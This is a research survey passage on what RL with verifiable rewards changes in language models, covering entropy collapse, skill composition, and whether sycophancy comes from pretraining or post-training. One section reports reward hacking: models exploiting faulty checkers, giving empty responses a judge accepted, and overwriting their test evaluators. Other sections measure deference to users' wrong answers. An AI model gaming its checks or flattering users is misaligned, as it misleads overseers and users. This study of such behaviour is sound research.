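Entropy is an average, so it does not show where in a response the probabilities changed. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one from SimpleRL and one with the DAPO recipe. Each trained model wrote responses to the AIME 2024 problems, and the researchers measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at every position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.69 for completely different ones.

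The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose again slightly towards the end. When the researchers trained the same base model with SFT, the changes were larger and affected more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes.

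To test whether these few positions matter, they swapped tokens between the models during generation, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model writes the response, but the trained model chooses the next token wherever the two models diverge by more than a threshold. In the reverse version, the trained model writes the response and the base model chooses at those positions. After a set number of swaps, the model writing the response finishes alone. The table gives the results on AIME 2024. Its token counts leave out swaps where both models picked the same token.

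| Main writer | Tokens from | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing fewer than 40 tokens per response with SimpleRL's choices gave the base model SimpleRL's accuracy, and replacing about 30 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed that accuracy. Results on AIME 2025 were similar. Most of the base model's substitutes looked sensible in context but led to mistakes later in the reasoning. The swaps need the trained model at every position because the experiment finds the important positions by comparing the two models, and the base model could not have found them alone.

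Training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Where the two models clearly diverged, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 90 percent of cases for SimpleRL and over 80 percent for DAPO. In about 30 percent of cases, it was already the base model's most probable token. The base model gave a probability below 1 percent to only about 5 percent of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

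This is good evidence for reweighting at the level of tokens, but small changes multiply over a whole response. Suppose training raises the probability of each of 38 tokens from 30 to 80 percent. A response containing all 38 becomes (0.8/0.3)^38, or about 10^16, times as probable. Other responses may solve the problem equally well, so neither this figure nor a list of plausible tokens shows whether the base model could solve it. Only the base model's pass@k can show that. Meng, Huang and colleagues caution that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter more than their number suggests.

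### How much variety can the reward tilt remove?

Suppose a model has four solutions to a problem, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two are correct. The entropy over the four solutions is 1.28 nats. The reward tilt with E = e² changes the probabilities to 0.540, 0.405, 0.037 and 0.018, which lowers the entropy to 0.89 nats.

If we treat each solution as a single token, the formula from Hao and colleagues explains why entropy falls. The threshold between common and rare solutions is e^(−1.28), or 0.28. Both correct solutions are above it and both wrong ones are below it, so all four updates lower entropy. If the two rarer solutions had been correct instead, entropy would have risen at first.

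A stronger tilt makes the wrong solutions less likely, but it never changes the four-to-three ratio between the two correct ones. In the limit, their probabilities are 57 and 43 percent. The entropy is then 0.68 nats, the same as for the base model's mix of correct solutions, and the tilt alone can't lower this model's entropy any further.

A real model can word a correct solution in many ways, so the limit should usually be well above zero. A token entropy of 0.018 is therefore hard to explain by the tilt alone, unless the correct responses were nearly all alike from the start.

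*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) provides a more direct test, using problems whose valid solutions a solver program can list. Across GRPO checkpoints from step 25 to step 450, accuracy on a single attempt more than tripled, but the share of valid solutions that the model found fell by 43 percent. In a separate PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, while the share found in 320 samples fell from 0.337 to 0.111. Under the tilt, higher accuracy would have put more valid solutions into the same number of samples, so the share should have risen.

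Among valid GRPO solutions, the entropy of the opening step fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats. The tilt would have left the mix of openings among valid solutions to each problem unchanged. Entropy fell most at the first decisions, which agrees with the large changes that Meng, Huang and colleagues found near the start of responses.

### What takes variety below that limit

Ordinary gradient updates can sharpen the distribution among correct responses without any noise, because they raise the probability of a common correct response faster than that of a rare one. If each of the same four solutions has one adjustable score and training follows the average gradient, then by the time the model succeeds 99 percent of the time, the first solution has a probability of 81 percent and the second 18 percent. The entropy is 0.54 nats, already below the tilt's limit. A tilt to the same success rate would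 leave them at 57 and 42 percent, with an entropy of 0.74 nats. The ordinary gradient therefore selects by reward and also does a kind of sharpening among the correct responses.

Clipping is another cause. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen, Llama and OLMo models coin-toss rewards, and entropy fell under the standard caps. Rare tokens reach the caps most easily, so the upper cap lowers entropy by limiting rewards that would spread probability out, while the lower cap raises it by limiting penalties on rare tokens. With both caps set 20 percent from the old probability, the upper one had the larger effect. The proofs of these effects depend on conditions that can fail in principle, but the conditions held in the researchers' measurements.

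Clipping cannot be the whole explanation under true rewards, because most of the fall in entropy occurred without it in experiments by Jin and colleagues. With only one update per batch of rollouts, the caps never take effect, yet entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12. With four updates per batch, it fell to 0.067 without clipping and to 0.018 with the usual caps.

Chance in sampling also matters. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes collapse in long runs to variance that accumulates and degrades the distribution the model is trained towards. It also lists studies that attribute collapse to clipping, the model's architecture or training dynamics. These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably varies by training recipe.

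### What happens to traits the checker ignores

Some traits, such as agreeing with an irrelevant remark by the user, have no bearing on correctness. If such a trait appears in 40 percent of responses and two of eight rollouts are correct, both correct rollouts will have the trait 16 percent of the time and neither will 36 percent of the time. Training therefore rewards the trait or its absence by accident in slightly more than half of such groups. These accidental effects cancel on average over many runs, but may not cancel within a single run.

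Random updates move the share of rollouts with a trait less as that share nears 0 or 100 percent, because the rollouts then differ less in the trait. If a single score controls the trait, a typical random update moves a share of 40 percent about eleven times as far as a share of 95 percent. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore drift to opposite habits and stay there. Real batches average out some of this noise over many problems, so the size of the drift in practice has to be measured.

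Sharpening is more predictable because it favours whatever is already common. Suppose that, in the four-solution example, the first correct solution agrees with the user's remark and the second does not. The tilt would leave agreement at 57 percent of correct responses, but the ordinary gradient would raise it to 81 percent by the time the model succeeded 99 percent of the time. If the second solution had been more common, the ordinary gradient would have lowered agreement instead.

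Jin and colleagues' results show a sign of this polarisation. They trained only on mathematics but also tested IF-Eval, a benchmark of instruction following. Ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch raised the score on a single attempt from 22.7 to 29.8 percent, but pass@64 fell from 80.5 to 70.4 percent. The model succeeded more often but on fewer prompts, so it became more consistent, for better on some prompts and for worse on others. This test cannot separate the effects of chance, sharpening and useful learning that carried over from mathematics.

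### Does preserving entropy restore what the model lost?

Several methods try to prevent collapse by changing the updates that cause it. Clip-Higher raises the upper cap, from 20 to 28 percent in Jin and colleagues' runs, so that the probabilities of rare rewarded tokens can grow more. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, cancels the updates for the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance, and KL-Cov penalises change only at those tokens. Jin and colleagues compared these methods on five mathematics benchmarks and on two tests outside the training subject, a code test and IF-Eval.

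| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, pass@64 | Code and instructions, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
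| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Entropy bonus, starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

On mathematics, preserving entropy raised pass@64 by 2 to 5 points over GRPO with four updates and hardly changed the score on a single attempt. Outside mathematics, no method regained the untrained model's coverage, and the run with the highest entropy did worst. The other entropy-preserving runs lost coverage only on IF-Eval, and they solved more coding problems within 64 attempts than the untrained model did. Higher entropy makes tokens more varied, which helps coverage only if some of the extra variety leads to correct answers.

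*Reasoning with Exploration* proposed adding an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration, but Jin and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both found that such a term can speed up the collapse in entropy. The term gives larger updates to high-entropy tokens, where entropy changes most in whichever direction it is already moving, so it amplifies a decline that has begun.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports mixed experience with Clip-Cov. Without it, entropy sometimes stayed up while accuracy fluctuated. One run with it did well in early tests, but its responses later became much shorter. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to overtraining. It argues that, with the usual number of rollouts, most updates already count as overtraining if the goal is to preserve the range of problems the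 model can solve given many attempts.

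## When does training take a model beyond its starting point?

Most comparisons so far trained models for a few hundred steps on a single subject, and the trained models solved few problems that their starting checkpoints could not. The strongest evidence against pure reweighting comes from longer runs on more varied tasks and from artificial tasks where researchers know which skills the model had before training.

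### Longer training on more tasks

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 2,000 steps, several times as long as most open runs. DeepSeek had already trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Some of the puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate problems and their answers.

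Long runs tend to stall as the rollouts become alike. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues set the upper and lower caps separately, discarded groups in which every rollout had the same reward, and kept a KL penalty. They also periodically replaced the penalty's reference copy with the current model.

The reward tilt suggests why these resets matter. Suppose a correct response has a probability of one in a million and the penalty allows a tilt of E = e² ≈ 7.39. With a fixed reference copy, its probability ends at about 7.4 in a million. If the trained model then becomes the new reference, another round multiplies the odds by 7.39 again. After seven rounds the odds have grown by e^14, or about 1.2 million, and the response has a probability of 55 percent. The penalty restrains each round but not the whole run. (In practice, the response must also turn up in a rollout.)

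Liu and colleagues report many tasks that the starting checkpoint never solved, however many responses they sampled, but that the trained model solved every time. If this is right, reweighting does not, in any practical sense, describe what training did on those tasks.

### Counting solutions gained, kept and lost

Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which reaches a much less favourable conclusion about the same family of models. Wu and colleagues define a model's effective support there as the set of correct solutions that it gives a probability above zero. Since a language model gives every string some probability, they replace zero with a small threshold and call the result empirical support.

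If a solution does not appear in 8,192 attempts, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 1 in 2,700 per attempt. With 2,048 attempts, which the researchers used on most other subjects, the limit is about 1 in 700. A sample of any size can show that a solution is rare, but not that the starting checkpoint would never produce it.

Wu and colleagues' totals of problems gained, kept and lost depend on this threshold. The method counts all correct responses to a problem as one solution, so it does not detect new ways of solving problems that the starting checkpoint could already solve.

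The second version of the ProRL model kept 93 percent of the starting checkpoint's solutions but lost more than three times as many as it gained. In mathematics, the first version gained 5 problems and lost 56. On factual questions, science, code and other tests, it gained 31 and lost 107.

These totals exclude Reasoning Gym, where ProRL had claimed some of its most striking gains. Wu and colleagues examined those puzzles separately and found that strict answer formats had penalised the starting checkpoint, for example when it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome or wrote a fraction in a different notation from the reference answer. After they improved the prompts and the answer-extraction software, the starting checkpoint also came close to solving every graph-colouring and palindrome problem, given enough attempts.

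Some gains remained after these corrections, including on colouring larger graphs, a pattern puzzle called ARC 1D, a box-moving task, and dice problems. Wu and colleagues attribute some of them to better formatting and others to the model combining partial skills it already had. On all these tasks, the starting checkpoint's pass@k was low with few attempts but rose steadily with more.

Wu and colleagues also compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same starting model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and dataset. The table shows how many problems each model gained and lost with 256 attempts.

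| Test | SFT, gained / lost | DAPO, gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

Longer training did not help by itself. When the researchers ran DAPO on ProRL's starting checkpoint, the number of OlympiadBench problems lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. ProRL's gains therefore probably depended on its varied tasks and its measures against stalling as well as longer training.

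### Learning to combine known skills

The ProRL comparisons cannot show which skills the starting checkpoint already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. In this first stage, they showed the model each function's definition, collected its correct responses, and fine-tuned it on those responses with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

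The second stage used nested functions. If one function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses a string, applying both to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit". This is a Level 2 problem, and a problem with five nested functions is Level 5. The researchers trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so it had seen every test function alone but none of the test combinations.

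Reinforcement learning on single functions alone brought accuracy on them to about 90 percent, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent at Level 2 and near zero at Level 3 and above. When training included Level 2 problems, accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 percent at Level 3 and from 1 to 15 percent at Level 4, although the model had never trained on problems that deep.

Supervised training on the same Level 2 problems did much worse than reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. The resulting model reached 15 percent at Level 2 and at most 2.6 percent at Level 3, compared with 64 and 27 percent for reinforcement learning on Level 2 alone.

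The pass@k results are harder to explain by reweighting. On Levels 1 and 2, the starting checkpoint caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts increased, as in most of Yue and colleagues' comparisons. On harder problems, the gap widened. At Level 5, the trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

Reinforcement learning on Level 2 also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made on Level 3 problems. According to another language model that classified the responses, more than half of the starting checkpoint's responses ignored the nesting altogether. After training, none did, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

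Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on whether we treat each nesting or the whole solution as one behaviour. Suppose the starting checkpoint handles each nesting correctly 10 percent of the time, training raises this to 80 percent, and the model never misapplies a single function. A Level 5 problem has four nestings, so its success rate rises from 0.01 percent to 41 percent. Given 1,024 attempts, the starting checkpoint would solve such a problem about 10 percent of the time. Training made each nesting eight times as reliable, which is ordinary reweighting, but it made a whole correct solution about 4,100 times as likely.

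Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 percent of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35 percent. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely.

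### Conditions for learning to combine skills

Later studies have found similar gains, but only under certain conditions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to update data structures such as arrays and search trees. One group practised single operations, such as one insertion, and another practised sequences of operations for the same number of training steps.

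Practice on sequences improved performance on sequences and usually preserved or improved it on single operations. Practice on single operations helped little with sequences, particularly ones that mixed insertions with deletions. One reason is that errors compound, so a model that performs each operation correctly 98 percent of the time completes 30 in a row only 55 percent of the time. Working through a sequence also produces intermediate states that never appear in single-operation practice.

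*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit in mathematics. Models often exceeded 69 percent on the separate skills they had practised, but almost always failed when a solution required two of those skills together. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues, whose own results differ, attribute the difference to OMEGA's training, which never rewarded combining skills.

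Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found less evidence of new skills. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct problems in a number system of 11 elements with scrambled symbols. Evaluation problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, while inversion problems gave the result and asked for the starting value. They first used SFT to teach the model to reason forwards, backwards or both ways on problems of two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning, using problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

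| Strategies taught in SFT | Test problems | After SFT | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

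Training on the longer problems made backward reasoning much more reliable, and a model that knew both strategies learned which one suited each type of problem. But the models that knew only one strategy did not learn the other. Their scores on the type of problem their strategy didn't suit stayed near 9 percent, about what random guessing among 11 symbols would give.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also built problems that chained several parts together. When SFT included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning extended this ability to chains of three to five parts, in which each part could also be longer. When SFT covered only the separate skills, reinforcement learning on the same longer chains brought no improvement. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

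One possible explanation is that the two experiments started with tasks at different distances from what the model could do. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the shortest combinations, some of which the model could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more parts and used a much smaller model. A guess also earned their reward about one time in eleven, which made it less informative than a reward for a correctly transformed string, which a guess almost never earns.

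Other recent work is divided. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extended the string task with 10 ways of routing inputs between functions, and found that reinforcement learning can extract separate skills from combined SFT examples and recombine them in new ways. SFT on combined examples also generalised better than SFT on isolated skills. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on writing small programs. It found that a handful of SFT examples with no shortcut solutions taught the models to combine skills, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

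A study of Countdown, *How does RL induce skill composition* (2025), reports an intermediate result. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and found expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep ones, and some deep structures remained difficult.

### How small steps can travel far

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect few new solutions. They prove that training on a model's own rollouts cannot reach a response whose probability is exactly zero, but no response has a probability of exactly zero. A second theorem covers responses below the sampling threshold. It assumes that such a response never appears as a rewarded rollout, so its probability changes only when training penalises wrong responses. In that case, the probability can grow at most by a factor of

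exp(2 × η × T × K)

where η is the step size, T the length of the response in tokens, and K the number of updates. Wu and colleagues treat this factor as negligible, because a vanishingly small number times a fixed factor is still vanishingly small.

The threshold in their experiments, however, is 1 in 2,700, which is not vanishingly small. A 1,000-token response with a probability of one in a million crosses this threshold if each token becomes 0.6 percent more probable. The theorem also leaves out the effect of training on other problems, which changes the same parameters. It explains why new solutions should be rare in short runs on a narrow set of problems, but does not rule them out.

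Training can reward a response only if it appears in a rollout, but each update changes which responses are likely to appear next. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps. The model takes the first step in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and when it does, it completes the second step 1 time in 1,000, so it solves the problem in one attempt out of a million. If training includes 2,000 such problems with eight rollouts each, one pass through them has a 1.6 percent chance of producing at least one full solution.

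Adding 2,000 easier problems that need only the first step would produce about 16 successes per pass, which training can reinforce. If the model eventually takes the first step half the time, including on the hard problems, it begins to produce full solutions.

| Stage | First step | Second step, after the first | Full solution | Expected successes in 16,000 rollouts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
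| Start | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.016 |
| After training on the easier problems | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 8 |
| After further training on the hard problems | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 4,000 |

With 8,192 attempts, the starting checkpoint would have less than a 1 percent chance of solving one of the hard problems, so Wu and colleagues' method would almost always count a solution found after training as new. Training still reinforced only responses that the current model had produced. The two positions are compatible because each update reweights what the current model already does, while the whole run can take the model well outside the starting checkpoint's practical support.

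The reward tilt could also raise a solution's probability from one in a million to one in four, with an E of about 333,000. Taken literally, the reweighting formula therefore permits almost any new solution. Experiments can test the narrower claim that training rarely makes a solution common if the starting checkpoint would not produce it in a feasible number of attempts.

Training on easier problems first helps with hard ones only if what the model learns carries over. Results from He and colleagues show that practice on single operations often does not teach a model to chain them, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that more practice on short problems did not improve either single-strategy model on longer ones. Useful intermediate problems seem to need some of what the model has yet to master, including having to combine skills. What a model can learn therefore depends on the order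 and mix of its training problems as well as its starting checkpoint.

### Exploits that a model does not produce

Faulty checkers provide another test of whether a response must appear before training can reinforce it. Sometimes a checker rewards a wrong response because it contains a certain word or format. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable only if the model can produce that word or format often enough for training to reinforce it.

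Egashira and colleagues ran arithmetic experiments with faults built into the checker. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model's real success rate ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the success rate levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because the trigger brought too little extra reward. The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model used it at the start of training, so a trigger that the model never produces should do no damage.

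When an exploit is rare, chance affects whether a run learns it. In one set of runs with another language model judging the answers, five of ten random seeds collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. In coding experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, the model could overwrite the program that tested its answers, but only two of eight runs with reinforcement learning alone learned to do so.

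None of these experiments tests the same exploit on both a weak model and a strong one. The idea that a model never learns an exploit it is too weak to produce is therefore an extrapolation from results on rare triggers. It also holds only while the model remains too weak. In one run by Gupta and Joshi with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and became rarer, then returned and succeeded. By the end, 99.9 percent of responses used the exploit and 1.2 percent were correct.

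### The models that researchers can compare

Most comparisons between starting and trained models use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' counts cover models with up to 14 billion, and Yuan, He and Krishnamurthy and their colleagues experimented on models with 8 billion or fewer.

Results from these models may not carry over to much larger ones. A larger starting checkpoint has more skills to combine and solves more intermediate problems by chance, which should make it easier to reach new solutions step by step. It also already solves more problems, so a larger share of its gains on ordinary tests could come from reweighting. ProRL suggests that longer training and a wider range of tasks could matter too.

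Outsiders cannot test these possibilities on the largest commercial systems of 2026, because the developers have not released the checkpoints from just before reinforcement learning. Tests of the finished models can measure what the whole training process achieved, but not how much of it reinforcement learning added.

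## Is deference learned in pretraining or added later?

If reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards only reweights what a model already does, it can change how often the model defers only if the starting checkpoint already defers sometimes. It therefore matters whether models learn to defer in pretraining or later. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022, partly because they tested different behaviours. Their usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, also depends on two things that training can change separately.

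### The early dispute

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether models side with a user who states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Large models already did so after pretraining, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models and found that they sided with the user slightly or not at all. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly did. That same year, Wei and colleagues found the tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

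Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of free-form task. They also analyzed a public set of human preferences, where matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people chose. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. These results show that preference data can reward agreement, and many researchers concluded that preference training causes sycophancy. But because Sharma and colleagues tested finished assistants, their results don't show that the habit was absent before preference training.

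### Firmness, push and flips

Yao and colleagues tried to settle the question by running the same test at every available training stage, on 13 checkpoints from five lineages. A lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. They had the base, SFT, DPO and released versions of OLMo-2-7B; the SFT, DPO and released versions of Tülu-3-8B; and only the base and released versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Tülu 3 started from the Llama base model, so the five lineages contain four distinct base models.

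The multiple-choice questions came from four datasets. The main one was MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. Each model saw each question alone and then with one added sentence naming an option, such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers wrote 40 such sentences, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They took each model's answer directly from its probabilities for the answer letters. When the models were allowed to continue writing, the letter they wrote matched that answer at least 98.5 percent of the time for all but two base models.

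Suppose a model gives Jupiter a probability of 80 percent and Saturn 10 percent when asked which planet has the shortest day. Its firmness against Saturn is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

firmness = log 0.80 − log 0.10 ≈ 2.1

The unit is the logit, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Now the user says the answer is Saturn, and the probabilities change to 25 percent for Jupiter and 65 percent for Saturn. Jupiter's lead is now log 0.25 − log 0.65 ≈ −1.0, so it has become a deficit. The push is the amount of lead that the claim removed:

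push = 2.1 − (−1.0) ≈ 3.0

A flip occurs when the answer named in the claim becomes the model's most probable answer. That requires a push at least as large as the firmness. (A large enough push does not quite guarantee a flip, because a third answer may overtake both.)

#### Equal pushes, unequal flip rates

For Llama-3.1 models, "I think the answer is X" produced a push of 2 to 4 logits. The table below uses a push of 3 logits and invented leads for five questions that both models answer correctly on their own. In this example, post-training multiplies each lead by 2.5.

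| Question | Base model's lead | Lead after the claim | Post-trained model's lead | Lead after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 7.0 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 10.0 | +7.0 |

The claim moved both models by exactly 3 logits every time, but the base model flips on four questions out of five and the post-trained model on one. A researcher who counted only flips would conclude that post-training had made the model much less deferential. The post-trained model's larger leads would also make it harder for a user to correct its wrong answers.

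Yao and colleagues found this pattern in the real models. Post-training multiplied firmness by about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, but changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The released models typically gave their preferred answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, yet they answered only 57 to 71 percent of the MMLU questions correctly. Within each model, the push differed by a factor of at most two or three between the least and the most firmly held answers, while the lead grew several-fold, so flips depended mostly on the lead.

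Greater confidence alone would not reduce flips. Power sharpening with an exponent of 2.5, for example, would make every lead 2.5 times as large. The push is the difference between two leads, so it would grow by the same factor, and the model would flip on the same questions as before. Flips become rarer only if firmness grows faster than the push. In the Llama lineage, firmness grew and the push stayed within the base model's range.

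De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found much the same with 56 models from six families. Each question offered a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without pressure, base models flipped under pressure 23.3 percent of the time and instruction-tuned ones 16.3 percent. After instruction tuning, the correct answer's typical lead over the wrong one grew by 10.75 logits, or 1.1 standard deviations when scaled by the spread of each model's leads. The models' sensitivity to pressure did not change detectably.

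The effect of instruction tuning varied with model size. It reduced the flip rate under the most effective kind of pressure in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The 7-point gap is a rough estimate because the paired results rest on only 87 distinct questions.

### What base models already do with a claim

Yao and colleagues ranked the added sentences by how hard each one pushed a model, then compared each base model's ranking with that of its released descendant. They chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement pushes harder than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across five lineages and four datasets, the direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Seven of the ten comparisons came out the same way every time.

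The 200 cases are not fully independent, because two lineages share a base model and the researchers picked the comparisons that mattered to their argument. Still, random reordering would have preserved only about half of the directions.

Credibility explains only part of the ranking. A user who insisted on an answer ranked above a professor who stated one, and a professor who "said" the answer ranked above one who "insisted" on it. Mentioning a letter in the prompt also had a large effect, even without endorsing it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, an unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this neutral sentence, and the effect of a professor or the user was about one logit larger.

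De Marez and colleagues similarly found that flips depended on the user naming an answer. Prompts in which the user claimed to be a professor or a child but endorsed no answer caused flips less than 1 percent of the time. Prompts that endorsed a wrong answer caused flips at rates ranging from 17 percent, when the user was very unsure of it, to 55 percent, when an expert backed it.

How post-training changed the size of these effects depended on the recipe. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, the effect of a professor or the user was two to four logits larger than that of the neutral sentence. In the released Llama and Tülu 3 models, both effects were roughly the same size as in the Llama base model. A small discount for sources described as unreliable appeared only after post-training.

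Model size made little difference to the basic result. Yao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. The base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 logits at every size, and the push did not shrink. Even before post-training, the larger models gave relatively more weight to the professor than to the user.

#### A study that found little deference in base models

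Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier reply by the model itself. Four of the five base models flipped on fewer than 4 percent as many prompts as their tuned versions. OLMo-2's flip rate on questions it knew rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT.

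The researchers also tested whether each base model's internal activity distinguished the prompts on which the tuned model had flipped its answer from those on which it had held it. They scored this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then subtracted the score for the same questions without the cue. A user's suggested answer added 0.17, while five other cues added 0.03 on average. A direct suggestion was therefore the only cue that left a clear trace in the base models' activity, which fits the ranking that Yao and colleagues found.

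The two studies still differ on how often base models flip. Yao and colleagues found that base models flip more often than their descendants when a claim precedes the question. Gupta and colleagues' main counts pool a user's suggestion with very different cues, which may explain part of the gap, but neither study explains the rest.

In the one exception, Qwen2.5-7B, the base version flipped on more prompts than the instruction-tuned version. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, so the base model may have learned some of an assistant's habits from that text. Gupta and colleagues could not test this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that every base model shows what pretraining on human text alone would produce.

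#### A direction for sycophancy

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in the internal activity of OLMo-3-7B at 17 pretraining checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to write about a character who agrees with everyone and about one who does not. They kept the coherent texts that showed the intended trait, then subtracted the model's average activity for the second set from its average for the first. The difference is a direction in the model's activity called a persona vector. Adding this vector while a model generates text should make its responses more sycophantic.

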